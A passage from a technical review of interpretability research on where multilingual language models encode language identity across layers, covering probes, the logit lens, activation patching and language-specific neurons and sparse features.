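| NusaX | Nearest neighbours | 65.8 | 25.1 | 29.4 |

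On all three test sets, the nearest-neighbour scores fall by 28 to 41 points in the middle layers and then rise again. The probe's scores fall by 1 to 9 points. The nearest-neighbour scores would fall if the languages moved closer together, but they would also fall if the content varied more.

The similarity between translations helps to explain the dip. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the average cosine similarity between a sentence and its translations was 0.59 at the first layer, 0.92 at the middle layer and 0.37 at the last. In the middle layer, languages whose sentences were more similar to their translations tended to have lower nearest-neighbour scores (correlations of −0.43 on FLORES-200 and −0.48 on NTREX-128).

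A high cosine similarity between translations could reflect a component that all activations share. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025), a study of how models move between languages internally, controls for this by subtracting the average similarity of unrelated sentences from that of translations. The difference was still largest in the middle layers, so translations have more in common there than unrelated sentences. This is evidence of shared meaning, but the activations may still encode which language the text is in.

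Nearest-neighbour and linear-probe scores can differ widely on the same vectors. At the last layer of LaBSE, the sentence encoder trained to give translations similar vectors, the nearest-neighbour score was 3.9 on FLORES-200, 1.6 on NTREX-128 and 0 on NusaX, so the languages no longer formed recognisable groups. Yet a linear probe on the same averaged vectors still scored 70.9, 74.4 and 65.4. Since LaBSE retains this much information about language despite being trained to ignore it, it isn't surprising that an ordinary text generator does too.

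NusaX gives the weakest support for the claim that a text's language can be recovered from every layer. The probe's score fell by 8.5 points in the middle layer and barely recovered by the last. Lopo and colleagues suggest that the model saw little of NusaX's languages in training. The nearest-neighbour scores are at a further disadvantage because the reference sentences always came from FLORES-200, a different kind of text.

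Two-dimensional plots also tend to show a U shape. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) used PCA and two other projection methods to plot activations from Qwen2-7B-Instruct on translated reasoning problems. The languages formed separate clusters near the input and output but mixed in between, which the paper takes as evidence that the middle layers encode universal meanings. *High-Dimensional Interlingual Representations of Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern in Aya Expanse 8B, Cohere's multilingual model. Languages barely overlapped at layers 0 and 32, but at layer 16 Chinese overlapped with French, and both English and Russian overlapped with Indonesian, though some sentences stayed outside the shared region.

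Such plots reduce several thousand dimensions to two, so the languages can look mixed even where a probe could separate them, as Holmström and colleagues' results suggest.

### Separation in the later layers

*CLaS-Bench* uses Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to follow instructions, and web text in 32 languages. Its language vectors come from 10 million tokens per language. Each binary probe learns to tell one language from a balanced mixture of others, so guessing would be right half the time.

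Probe accuracy rises above 99% at layer 14 (depth 0.44) and stays there. The average cosine between language vectors falls steadily through the model and is lowest in layers 22 to 32 (depth 0.69 to 1). The Fisher ratio and LDA accuracy also peak in the late layers, which is further evidence that the languages separate, since cosines alone wouldn't be enough to show it. The benchmark's analysis of Aya Expanse 8B shows the same pattern.

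From this, *CLaS-Bench* infers a hierarchy in which early layers encode language-agnostic features and later layers encode language-specific ones. There is good evidence that languages are more separated in the later layers, but much weaker evidence that the early layers are language-agnostic, because a smaller Fisher ratio does not mean that language information is absent. In Aya Expanse 8B itself, the plots in *High-Dimensional Interlingual Representations of Large Language Models* show language clusters with little overlap at layer 0. In Llama 3.1 8B, Kim and Lee's probes identified the language correctly 99.8% of the time after a single layer.

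### Related languages lie close together

Closely related languages tend to have similar representations. In all 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B, Martins and Dunn found that Spanish and Portuguese sentences were on average closer to each other's centroids than to the French one. *CLaS-Bench* compared the language vectors of all 32 languages and found high similarity within the Romance, Germanic and Slavic families. But it averaged the similarities over all layers, so the result doesn't show at what depth these groupings form.

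*Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) gives figures for one layer. It computed vectors for 19 languages at layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, all from the same parallel sentences, and grouped them by cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine:

| Languages | Cosine distance | Relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi and Urdu | 0.024 | Very closely related, different scripts |
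| Catalan and Galician | 0.027 | Both Romance |
| Bulgarian and Greek | 0.041 | Different branches of Indo-European, neighbouring countries |
| Basque and Turkish | 0.136 | Unrelated |
| Japanese and Chinese | 0.146 | Unrelated, partly shared characters |

Bengali joined the group with Hindi and Urdu at 0.050, and Spanish and French joined the Romance group at 0.056 and 0.086. Most of the tightest groups therefore consist of languages from the same family. These languages don't need a shared script to group closely, since Hindi and Urdu use different ones. When the researchers computed the vectors from different data, the three closest pairs stayed the same.

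Language family doesn't explain all of the similarities. Centuries of contact may explain why Bulgarian and Greek were closer to each other than Spanish was to Catalan and Galician. Another group contained Arabic, Thai, Swahili and Vietnamese, which belong to four different families. This group may not mean much, because hierarchical clustering keeps merging groups until everything is joined, so languages that resemble nothing else in the set can end up together. *High-Dimensional Interlingual Representations of Large Language Models* compared languages by region as well as by family in Aya Expanse 8B, and found stronger alignment within both kinds of group.

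A probe's average score over many languages can hide weak separation between closely related ones. In Llama 3.2 1B, the 200-language probe scored between 0.84 and 0.89 on Galician at every layer, well below its scores on Spanish.

### Can both be right?

The four studies differ in almost every choice that could affect the result:

| Study | Model | Vector | Languages | Shape of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
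| Kim and Lee | Six models, 7B to 20B | Last token | 5 | Mostly flat after layer 1 |
| Martins and Dunn | Llama 3.2 1B | Average over tokens | 3, then about 200 | Nearly flat |
| Lopo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Average over tokens | Up to 204 | Slight dip (probe), deep dip (nearest neighbours) |
| *CLaS-Bench* | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Single tokens | 32 | Rising |

Much of the conflict comes from the measures. The flat curves plot accuracy or F1, which level off once the languages are distinguishable. The clearest evidence for a late peak is the Fisher ratio, which does not level off then. Language can be decodable at every layer even if the languages are most widely separated in the last third of the model.

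Martins and Dunn do report distances as well as accuracies, and those look nearly flat too. But they standardised the distances within each layer, and that puts a limit on them. Suppose the three languages form tight clusters, each a distance of 1 from the other two. Of the nine distances between a language and a centroid, three are then 0 and six are 1, so the mean is 2/3 and the standard deviation is √2/3. Each language's standardised distance to its own centroid is

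(0 − 2/3) / (√2/3) = −√2 ≈ −1.41

The answer would be the same if the clusters were 100 apart instead, though uneven clusters can push one language somewhat past −1.41. Even so, there is a slight trend in the direction that *CLaS-Bench* would predict. Between the first eight layers and the last eight, the average on Europarl falls from −1.10 to −1.24 for Spanish and from −1.21 to −1.30 for Portuguese. French, already the most distinct, moves slightly the other way, from −1.53 to −1.48.

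*Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) compares methods of identifying the language a model is using internally and notes that they can give different answers for the same prompt at the same layer. It also notes that methods based on where an activation lies can confuse the language with the script, the way the text is divided into tokens, or the type of text. The type of text may explain why the Portuguese sentences landed next to the French centroid.

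The choice of measure can't explain all of the disagreement, because two of the studies report probe accuracy on nearly the same model and still differ. Kim and Lee's probe reaches 99.8% at layer 1 of Llama 3.1 8B, while the probes in *CLaS-Bench* don't pass 99% until layer 14 of the instruction-tuned version, which has the same size and number of layers. Instruction tuning could matter, but differences in the vectors probed and the languages tested seem more likely explanations.

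Kim and Lee use a token that comes after the whole sentence, whereas *CLaS-Bench* appears to train its probes on tokens from anywhere in the text. Many tokens, such as a comma, a number or a name, belong to no particular language, and the model can only mark them as, say, Portuguese by using context. If that takes several layers, probes on single tokens will improve at later layers than probes on a final token or an average. Part of the rise in *CLaS-Bench* may reflect how many layers the language signal takes to reach every position. The 32 languages in *CLaS-Bench* also include close pairs such as Czech and Slovak, or Danish and Norwegian, while Kim and Lee's five include no pair closer than Spanish and French.

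The flat curves aren't limited to small models, since Kim and Lee found them in models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. It is unknown whether small models show the late peak, because neither Martins and Dunn nor Lopo and colleagues computed a Fisher ratio.

It isn't clear what the probes detect in the first few layers. Programs such as fastText can identify a language from word forms alone, and an average over early vectors is still close to a list of the words in the sentence. High accuracy at layer 1 may therefore mean only that the vectors still contain the input words. None of the four studies compares its probes with a classifier given only the tokens, which would show how much the model adds. The best evidence that it adds something is Martins and Dunn's priming experiment, in which the representations of the same words moved towards a different language when the context changed.

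Results for the middle layers also conflict. The probe's score dips there on all three test sets that Lopo and colleagues used, yet Spanish and Portuguese become easier to recognise in the middle of Llama 3.2 1B, and *CLaS-Bench* reports a steady decline in the similarity of language vectors, with no U shape. The choice of languages may explain the conflict, as the largest dip was on low-resource Indonesian languages. Differences between the models may also explain it, and nobody has yet run nearest neighbours and the Fisher ratio on the same activations from one model. GPT-OSS-20B is an exception to the late peak, as Chinese became much harder to recover in its last layer.

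None of these curves shows which layers the model relies on to choose its output language. *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) removed a language direction from one layer at a time in the 24-layer model Qwen 3.5-2B as it responded to Chinese prompts. Removing it from an early or middle layer left the share of Chinese characters in the output at its usual 89%, but removing it from the last layer cut the share to 18%.

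## What intermediate predictions show about the middle layers

A probe can show that a middle layer encodes which language a text is in, but not what the model would write if it stopped there. To find that out, researchers skip the remaining layers and turn the middle layer's vector directly into a prediction. Even when the prompt contains no English, the predicted words are often English. Since 2024, researchers have argued over whether this means multilingual models work in English internally.

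### The logit lens

A model normally applies its unembedding step only after the last layer. But the residual stream has the same number of coordinates at every layer, so nothing prevents a researcher from applying the step earlier. This is the logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist proposed in 2020 (logits are the scores that a model converts into probabilities). For an activation h from any layer, it computes

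p = softmax(W_U · norm(h))

Here norm rescales the activation, as the model does before its real output. Each row of the matrix W_U is the output vector for one token in the vocabulary, and a token's score is the dot product of its output vector with the rescaled activation. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The method needs no training.

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) applied the lens to Meta's Llama 2 models, whose training text was about 90% English. One of their prompts lists four French words with their Chinese translations, then gives the French word *fleur* and an opening quotation mark where the Chinese word should go. At that quotation mark, the last layer correctly predicts 花, but middle layers predict "flower".

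A token such as "an" occurs in English, French and German, so it's often impossible to say which language a predicted token belongs to. The researchers therefore chose 139 Chinese words that are single tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary and have single-token English translations. At each layer they could then compare the probability of the right Chinese word with that of its English equivalent. In the largest version, which has 80 layers, translation into Chinese went through three phases:

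| Layers | Relative depth | What the lens predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | Up to 0.50 | Almost any token (entropy of 14 bits, where 15 would be a uniform guess) |
| 41–70 | 0.51 to 0.88 | The right concept, mostly in English (1 to 2 bits) |
| 71–80 | 0.89 to 1 | The right word in Chinese |

The two smaller versions showed the same pattern, and so did a task where the model had to fill in a missing word from its description. When the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, Chinese rose alongside English. Wendler and colleagues suspect that the vocabulary is partly responsible, because all their Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French words and 13% of the Russian ones. The model seemed to go through English less when it had a token for the whole word.

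### What the lens leaves out

An activation can produce English predictions without containing anything specifically English. Suppose activations have three coordinates. The first represents the concept of a book, the second separates English output words from Portuguese ones, and the third has no effect on any word's score. The output vector for "book" is (3, −1, 0) and the one for *livro* is (2, 1, 0), so the concept adds more to the score of the English word, as we might expect after mostly English training.

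In a middle-layer activation of (4, 0, 5), let the 5 in the third coordinate represent an instruction to answer in Portuguese. The lens gives "book" a score of 12 and *livro* a score of 8, which makes "book" about 55 times as likely. It would give the same scores if the third coordinate were −5, an instruction to answer in English. If a later layer moves the Portuguese instruction into the second coordinate, the activation becomes (4, 5, 0) and the scores become 7 and 13, which makes *livro* much more likely. The lens shows a switch from English to Portuguese, even though the earlier activation already contained the instruction to answer in Portuguese and a linear probe could have read it from the third coordinate.

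Llama 2's output matrix has full rank, so every direction in an activation affects the lens's scores, though some affect them very little. To estimate how much of an activation the lens picks up, Wendler and colleagues divided the activation's average squared cosine with all the output vectors by the same average among the output vectors themselves. The square root of this ratio, which they call token energy, was around 20% until layer 70 and then rose to about 30% as Chinese became dominant in the predictions. Most of what the middle layers carry therefore has little to do with the next word. It may include context, or the language to answer in.

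### Other training data, newer models

If English dominates the middle layers because it dominates the training data, a model trained on more Japanese should behave differently. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compared three 40-layer models. Llama 2 was trained on almost no Japanese, Swallow was Llama 2 trained further on text that was 90% Japanese, and LLM-jp was trained on equal amounts of English and Japanese. Many Japanese words take several tokens, so the researchers calculated a word's probability by multiplying the lens probabilities of its successive tokens.

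On Japanese tasks, Llama 2's middle layers favoured English and Swallow's were mixed. LLM-jp's favoured Japanese, with almost no English when the task was entirely in Japanese. LLM-jp's middle layers leaned towards English when it had to produce French, and towards Japanese when it had to produce Chinese. Swallow didn't follow this pattern when translating between French and Chinese, and Zhong and colleagues couldn't explain why. Still, the results show that a model's middle layers need not favour English, or favour the same language for every task.

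Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) make the strongest case for English in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, which examines whole sentences instead of single words. They had four models write 720 sentences each and checked whether each word's English equivalent appeared among the lens predictions. For Mandarin, it appeared for 71% of words in Gemma 2 27B, 69% in Mixtral 8x22B, 55% in Llama 3.1 70B and 41% in Aya 23 35B, the model with the widest range of training languages. Nouns and verbs appeared in English most often, while words like "the" and "of" rarely did in Llama and Aya. The shares for European languages are harder to interpret because some words, such as "water" in Dutch, are spelled the same in English.

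More recent tests suggest that how strongly intermediate predictions favor English depends on both the model and the method. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* repeated the single-word translation test on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, with English as neither the input nor the output language. English still had a high probability in Llama 2, but a lower one in Aya 23 and the lowest in Apertus, a multilingual model in which the target language's probability also rose earlier.

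The study then used three methods to read the same activations, which came from questions in ten languages other than English. The first was the ordinary logit lens. The second was the tuned lens, which first applies a learned transformation to each layer's activation so that it resembles a last-layer activation. The third fits a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution to each language's activations and finds which distribution a new activation most likely belongs to. The logit lens gave English the most weight, while the other two methods favoured the language of the question. In the third quarter of Llama 3.1's layers, for example, the logit lens still gave English a high probability when the Gaussian method already favoured the question's language.

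Neither alternative is neutral. The tuned lens learns to reproduce the model's final prediction, which isn't in English, so it may erase the signal researchers are looking for. Wendler and colleagues avoided it for that reason. The clouds come from text in known input languages, so they mainly measure resemblance to the language being read. In the two models checked, Apertus and OLMo 2, the two kinds of method seldom identified the same leading language at any stage of training. Instruction tuning, which often uses mostly English examples, had surprisingly little effect on the results.

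*Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) applied the lens to models that write out their reasoning. On difficult science questions in English, Alibaba's Qwen3 shifted to English tokens at an earlier layer than a newer Swallow model and CAT-Thinking, both adapted to Japanese. The two adapted models had similar curves until the last few layers, where Swallow moved towards English and CAT-Thinking moved away from it. The paper takes this as a sign that reasoning in Japanese isn't a surface effect. But if the two models differ only in their last few layers, the choice of language could well happen late. The lens also couldn't separate Japanese from Chinese in this study, since the two share many characters. The paper calls such evidence suggestive rather than causal.

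### Changing the word and the language separately

Activation patching can test causes by copying a vector from the run on a source prompt into the same layer of the run on a target prompt. If the output then matches some feature of the source prompt, the copied vector carried information about that feature in a form the later layers could use.

Dumas and colleagues, in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, did this in Llama 2 7B, whose 32 layers they number from 0 to 31. Suppose the source prompt asks for the German word for "book" in Italian, and the target prompt asks for the French word for "lemon" in Chinese. The researchers replaced the vector at the last token, just before the answer, in one layer at a time:

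| Patched layer | Most likely answer | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese | Nothing |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian | Output language |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian | Output language and concept |

Patches up to layer 11 don't change the answer because the vector doesn't yet hold anything about the task, and later layers fill in the language and the word from the rest of the target prompt. From layer 12, the vector carries the choice of Italian but not the concept of a book, so the model outputs the Italian word for "lemon". The vector also carries the concept of a book from around layer 16, though the paper is inconsistent about whether this last change starts at layer 16 or 17.

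These results also show that Chinese words appear in the logit lens when the model puts its answer into Chinese, well after the output language is set. In Llama 2, these words become prominent only in about the last five layers, but a patch can set the output language from layer 12, at a depth of about 0.4.

To change only the concept, the researchers patched a different token, the one at the end of the word to be translated. They replaced its vector at a starting layer and every layer after it. When they started at any layer from 0 to 15, the model answered "book" in Chinese. Starting later did not have this effect, presumably because the prompt's last token already contained the necessary information from the word.

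These experiments leave open whether the model has one concept of a book or a separate one for each language. The researchers therefore averaged the vectors for "book" over prompts with five input languages (German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian) and five output languages, and patched in the average. This made the model more likely to give the right Chinese word. If each language had its own version of the concept, the average should have been a confused mixture that didn't help. Averaging over several prompts in the same pair of languages did not produce this gain, so the benefit seems to come from mixing languages. The average also helped in five other models, including Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B. All the concepts were simple, however, and the researchers didn't test words like the German *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of being alone in the woods.

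Grammar may be partly shared too. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) patched activations from an English-to-French translation into Llama 3 while it translated English phrases into German. French usually puts the noun before the adjective, while German puts the adjective first. After a patch at layer 14, the lens showed a spike for the English noun in the middle layers, and the German noun began to rival the German adjective as the top prediction. The patch therefore seems to have carried over the French word order without the French words.

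### Translating whole sentences

Qian and Scherrer patched the colon at the end of prompts that ask for a whole sentence. To find out what information the patch carried, they compared vectors from different donor prompts, including one with the same sentence as the patched prompt and one with an unrelated sentence. If both work equally well, the effect can't come from the donor sentence's content.

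In Gemma 3 4B, when the donor prompt asked for English, the gain in similarity to the English reference translation jumped from about 8 points at layer 15 to 28.5 points at layer 16, regardless of which sentence the donor contained. The donor's sentence began to matter at layer 17. When both prompts asked for the same language, the right sentence improved the translation by 1.8 points and an unrelated one made it 2.4 points worse. In a separate four-choice reading test, patching from a version of the question that the model had answered correctly raised accuracy from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17. Patching from unrelated questions left accuracy near chance.

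Two other models showed the same order at different depths (in brackets):

| Model | Switch to English | Content | Choice between close languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | Layer 16 (0.47) | Layer 17 (0.50) | Layer 24 (0.71) |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Layer 18 (0.56) | Layer 19 (0.59) | Layer 28 (0.88) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Layer 13 (0.41) | Layer 14 (0.44) | Layer 24 (0.75) |

The last column has the weakest support. It comes from patches between Norwegian and Swedish and between Ukrainian and Russian, which in Gemma switched at most 12% and 8% of outputs, respectively. Patches between more distant target languages, such as Khmer and Chinese, switched up to 44%, mostly at layers 22 to 24. In Llama 3.1, the change to English happened gradually over layers 10 to 13.

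Qian and Scherrer describe the first stage as a default towards English. But the donor prompts contained a request for English, so the patches show that such a request takes effect early, not that a model asked for Chinese starts by defaulting to English.

It's also unclear why Italian could replace Chinese from layer 12 in Llama 2, when most languages other than English switched so late here. One reason may be that *Separating Tongue from Thought* measured only the first token of a word, while a translated sentence has many tokens, and the model can attend to the unpatched name of the target language again before producing each one. A patch at the colon might therefore change the language of the first word but not the rest of the sentence.

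### Shared features in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku finds the opposite of "small" when asked in English, French and Chinese. Researchers broke the model's activations into features, much as a sparse autoencoder does, and followed how these features affected one another and the answer. The same core features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three languages. These activated a feature for largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question.

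The researchers tested this account by changing one part at a time. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in whichever language it was using. When they replaced the features for "small" with those for "hot", it gave the opposite of "hot", again in the right language. Replacing the features that track the language, which lie in the first few layers at the last token, changed the language of the answer. But the replacement features had to be unnaturally strong. The synonym features, for instance, had to be six times as active as in an ordinary prompt.

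"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports how many features a paragraph shares with its translation. The overlap was highest in the middle layers, and it was greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts. English still had an advantage, because the shared features for largeness often had stronger direct connections to English output words than to French or Chinese ones.

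### Do the middle layers use English?

Schut and colleagues argue that models choose their main content words in a space centred on English and then convert them into the output language. Wendler and colleagues think the middle layers use concepts that are shared by all languages but lie closer to English output words because of the training data. English words would appear in the logit lens under both accounts, so the lens alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

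The averaging experiment doesn't settle whether the middle layers use English or language-neutral concepts either. It counts against separate concepts for each language, but averaging would work just as well if the model had already translated the German, Dutch and Russian words into the English word "book".

Schut and colleagues' best evidence comes from trying to steer models to write about a given topic in a given language. Steering vectors computed from English sentences generally worked better than vectors computed from sentences in the output language. We would expect this if the shared space leans towards English, but not if all languages have an equal place in it. However, English vectors might also work better simply because the model has learned English best.

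Other results fit a shared space better than translation through an intermediate language. Token energy was low in the layers where English dominated, so the activations there didn't look like English words ready to be output. LLM-jp's intermediate predictions favoured Japanese for one output language and English for another, so if the model translated through an intermediate language, it would need two. The most direct evidence comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, though it covers only a few short prompts. The same features were active in all three languages, and English was favoured only in their connections to the output.

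A better test would use distinctions that English lacks. Spanish has *rincón* for the inside of a corner and *esquina* for the outside, and Portuguese has *canto* and *esquina*, but English uses "corner" for both. If a model passed only the English word from its middle layers to its later ones, it should confuse the two when translating from Spanish to Portuguese without other clues. If a model translated both correctly, its middle layers would have to carry more than the word "corner", even if that was the lens's top prediction.

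A third possibility is that the model keeps track of the input language throughout and determines the output language in late layers. The first claim is well supported, because probes recover the input language from the middle layers, as Martins and Dunn's results show. This claim is compatible with either view of English, since one activation can contain the input language, a shared concept and a tendency towards English words. Support for the second claim depends on the task. A patch could set the language of a single word by the middle of Llama 2. When newer models translated sentences, however, the choice between closely related languages came at 70% of the model's depth or later, and even there few outputs changed.

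## Neurons and sparse features tied to one language

Patching can show that a layer's vector carries the choice of language, but not which part of the vector matters, because it replaces the whole vector at once. Other researchers score each neuron or sparse autoencoder feature by how much more it responds to one language than to others, call the high scorers language-specific, and count them in each layer. These counts sometimes peak near both the input and the output, and sometimes only near the output.

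### Scoring a neuron

A neuron in an MLP takes a weighted sum of the incoming vector's entries, using learned weights, and passes it through a non-linear function. This function makes a neuron a more natural unit to study than a coordinate of the residual stream. Because the function acts on each neuron's sum separately, rotating the neurons would change the model's behaviour, while rotating the residual stream need not.

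Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced a widely used score called language activation probability entropy (LAPE). They ran 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language through Llama 2 and other models, and recorded how often each neuron's activation was above zero. Let p_k be the share of tokens in language k on which a neuron is active. Dividing by the total over all languages gives

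q_k = p_k / (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_l)

and the score is the entropy of these values:

LAPE = −Σ q_k ln q_k

Suppose a neuron is active on 30% of Portuguese tokens, 2% of Spanish tokens and 2% of French tokens. Its values of q are 0.88, 0.06 and 0.06, and its entropy is 0.44 nats (the unit for entropy calculated with natural logarithms). A neuron that is equally active in all three languages has an entropy of ln 3, or 1.10 nats. A low score means that most of the activity comes from one or two languages.

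The score does not depend on how active a neuron is overall. A neuron active on 0.3%, 0.02% and 0.02% of tokens would also score 0.44, though it hardly ever fires. Tang and colleagues therefore take the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores and keep only those whose activation probability in at least one language exceeds the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities. In Llama 2 70B, this cut-off is 0.515, so the neuron in the example would fail. A neuron counts as specific to every language in which it exceeds the cut-off, so one neuron can belong to several languages.

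LAPE also doesn't measure how strongly a neuron fires. In Llama models, a neuron's output is the product of two numbers, and LAPE checks the sign of only one of them, so a neuron can count as active while adding almost nothing to the residual stream. Tang and colleagues tried a version based on average activation instead, but it separated the languages less cleanly. For example, switching off the neurons selected for Indonesian also made the model worse at predicting Spanish.

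### Scoring a sparse feature

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One explanation, known as superposition, is that a model has more concepts to represent than neurons and so spreads them over shared ones. A neuron that responds to both Portuguese and lists of dates would be a poor marker of Portuguese. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, scored SAE features for this reason. Their monolinguality score compares a feature's mean activation μ on a language L with the average of its means on the other languages. With K languages, the score of feature s is

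ν(s, L) = μ(s, L) − [1 / (K − 1)] Σ μ(s, I), summed over every language I other than L

The study ranked all the features in a layer for each of ten languages, using 100 parallel sentences per language. For most languages, one feature scored far above the rest, and some languages had a strong second feature. For example, feature 13788 in layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B was highly active on Chinese and almost inactive on the other nine.

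Monolinguality measures a difference in mean activation, so a feature can score high without being limited to one language. A feature with a mean activation of 50 on Spanish and 30 on every other language scores 20, while one that activates only on Spanish, with a mean of 5, scores 5. Some high-scoring features may be shared between related languages. In six layers of Gemma 2 2B, the second-ranked French feature was also one of the top two Spanish features.

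*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa et al., 2025) adapts LAPE to SAE features in a method called SAE-LAPE. The method keeps a feature if, in at least one language, it is active on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of text samples. It then assigns the feature to every language where its activation probability is at least half its highest probability in any language. A feature counts as language-specific if only one language qualifies. A feature with the rates in the earlier example (30%, 2% and 2%) would almost certainly pass, while a neuron with the same rates fails the cut-off for Llama 2 70B. A small difference in rates can change the label. A feature active on 40% of Spanish tokens and 19% of Portuguese tokens is specific to Spanish, but it would be shared if the Portuguese rate were 21%.

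LangFIR, the method of Wong and colleagues, needs text in only one language. To find Portuguese features, they take 100 Portuguese sentences and match each with a sequence of about the same length, drawn at random from the vocabulary's tokens. They run both sets through the model and the SAE and average each feature's activation over the tokens, so a feature counts as active on a sentence if it is active on any token in it. They keep the features active on every Portuguese sentence, then discard those also active on every random sequence. They can relax the default requirement of "every" to as little as 80%.

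Random tokens have no coherent content, so any feature they consistently activate probably relates to text in general. Nearly all the candidate features are of this kind. One in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B was active on 88% of tokens, and another responded to headings and punctuation. At a relative depth of about 0.9, typically fewer than five features per language, out of about 32,000, remain after these are excluded.

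The procedure never compares Portuguese with another language, so it could select a feature that is active on Romance languages in general. Wong and colleagues checked afterwards by measuring the top feature for each of five languages (English, Portuguese, German, Polish and Chinese) on text in all five. Apart from the English one, each feature was strongly active on its own language and near zero on the others. Portuguese was the only Romance language tested, so the check doesn't show whether the Portuguese feature is also active on Spanish.

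Features can also respond to the surrounding text. Deng and colleagues took sentences ending in a noun and replaced the noun with its translation into other languages. A French or Korean noun activated the Spanish features more after a Spanish sentence than it did alone, though less than a Spanish noun did. The noun's own French or Korean features became weaker. Both effects were larger in deeper layers, and larger for French nouns than for Korean ones. They used only five sentences per language, but the result is consistent with Martins and Dunn's priming experiment, in which the same words moved towards the language of the sentence before them. In the later layers, these features seem to reflect the language of the passage as well as that of the word.

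### Where the units lie

The earliest layer-by-layer counts of language-specific neurons peaked near the start and end of the model. In Llama 2 70B, which has 80 layers, Tang and colleagues found about 7,000 of these neurons in layer 2, around 100 in each layer from 5 to 47, and over 1,000 in each of the last four. They suggest that the first layers convert each language into a shared representation and the last layers convert it back into the words of a particular language. In support, they found that the model's representations of translations quickly become more similar in the early layers and then less similar towards the end. Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), who searched for neurons active on one language and inactive on others, also found them mainly in the early and late layers.

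More recent studies mostly find a single, late peak. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Language Arithmetics*, applied LAPE to 21 languages in four models, and *CLaS-Bench* applied it to 32. The table compares these profiles with those for SAE features:

| Study | Model | Unit | Languages | Layers with the most units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Llama 2 70B | Neurons | 7 | Layer 2 and the last four of 80 |
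| Tang and colleagues | BLOOM 7B | Neurons | 6 | Last three of 30 |
| Gurgurov and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Neurons | 21 | 17–28 of 32, highest at 27–28 |
| *CLaS-Bench* | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Neurons | 32 | 24–28 of 32 |
| Andrylie and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B | SAE features, MLP output | 15 | Middle to late |
| Wong and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | SAE features, residual stream | 5 | First and last |

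The two studies of Llama 3.1 neurons agree closely, but they are not independent, since they share a first author, a method and nearly the same model. Gurgurov and colleagues found few language-specific neurons before layer 16, apart from small peaks around layers 3–4 and 8–9, and *CLaS-Bench* reports that the number rises sharply from layer 16. Gurgurov and colleagues also found these neurons concentrated in the late layers of Mistral Nemo 12B and two sizes of Aya Expanse.

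The late peak is only partly a new finding. In Tang and colleagues' layer counts, BLOOM 7B, which was trained on a more even mix of languages than Llama 2, has no early peak. Its first four layers contain no language-specific neurons, and its last three contain 73% of them (counting a neuron once for each language it belongs to). Even in Llama 2 7B, where layer 1 has more of these neurons than any other layer, 65% are in the second half of the model. The counts for both models come from the same method and the same kind of text, so the difference probably comes from the models.

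None of these studies explains the difference, but vocabulary size may be part of it. Llama 2's vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, compared with 128,000 in Llama 3.1 and 250,000 in BLOOM. With a small vocabulary, much Vietnamese or Japanese text is split into short pieces that recur often, so a neuron in the first layers could identify the language by responding to a few of them. Vietnamese has the most neurons of any language in layer 2 of Llama 2 70B, with 1,589, but French also has over 1,000. A direct test would compare models that differ only in their vocabularies.

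Features shared by many languages tend to appear in earlier layers than language-specific ones. Andrylie and colleagues found 540 language-specific features among about two million in Llama 3.2 1B, mostly in the middle and late layers. Features shared by two to eight languages were also mostly in those layers, but those shared by nine to fifteen were mostly in the early and middle layers. *Disentangling and Steering Multilingual Representations*, a 2025 analysis of Gemma 2 2B in English, French, German, Arabic and Chinese, reports that shared features dominate the early layers and that the middle layers contain both shared and language-specific features.

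This could still be consistent with Wong and colleagues' finding that language-specific features are most numerous in the first and last layers, because a layer could have more of them than its neighbours and still consist almost entirely of shared features. For example, a rise from two Portuguese features to five would be a clear peak on a plot of counts but would barely change the proportions in a dictionary of 32,000 features.

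### Number, strength and selectivity

A claim that "language-specific information" is concentrated in some layer can refer to the number of language-specific units there, their activation strength, or their selectivity, and these can be highest in different layers. Suppose layer 3 has 20 features that average 1.0 on Portuguese and 0.5 on Spanish, while layer 28 has two that average 30 on Portuguese and 0 on Spanish. Layer 3 has more units, but those in layer 28 are stronger and more selective. If the feature directions have length 1 and are at right angles, the layer 3 features separate the means of the two languages by √(20 × 0.5²), or about 2.2, and the layer 28 features separate them by √(2 × 30²), or about 42.

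Wong and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1 8B partly fit this pattern. The number of features is highest in the earliest and latest layers, but the late features are much more strongly active than the early ones. A plot of the number alone would resemble Tang and colleagues' U shape, while a plot of the strength alone would resemble the late peak in *CLaS-Bench*.

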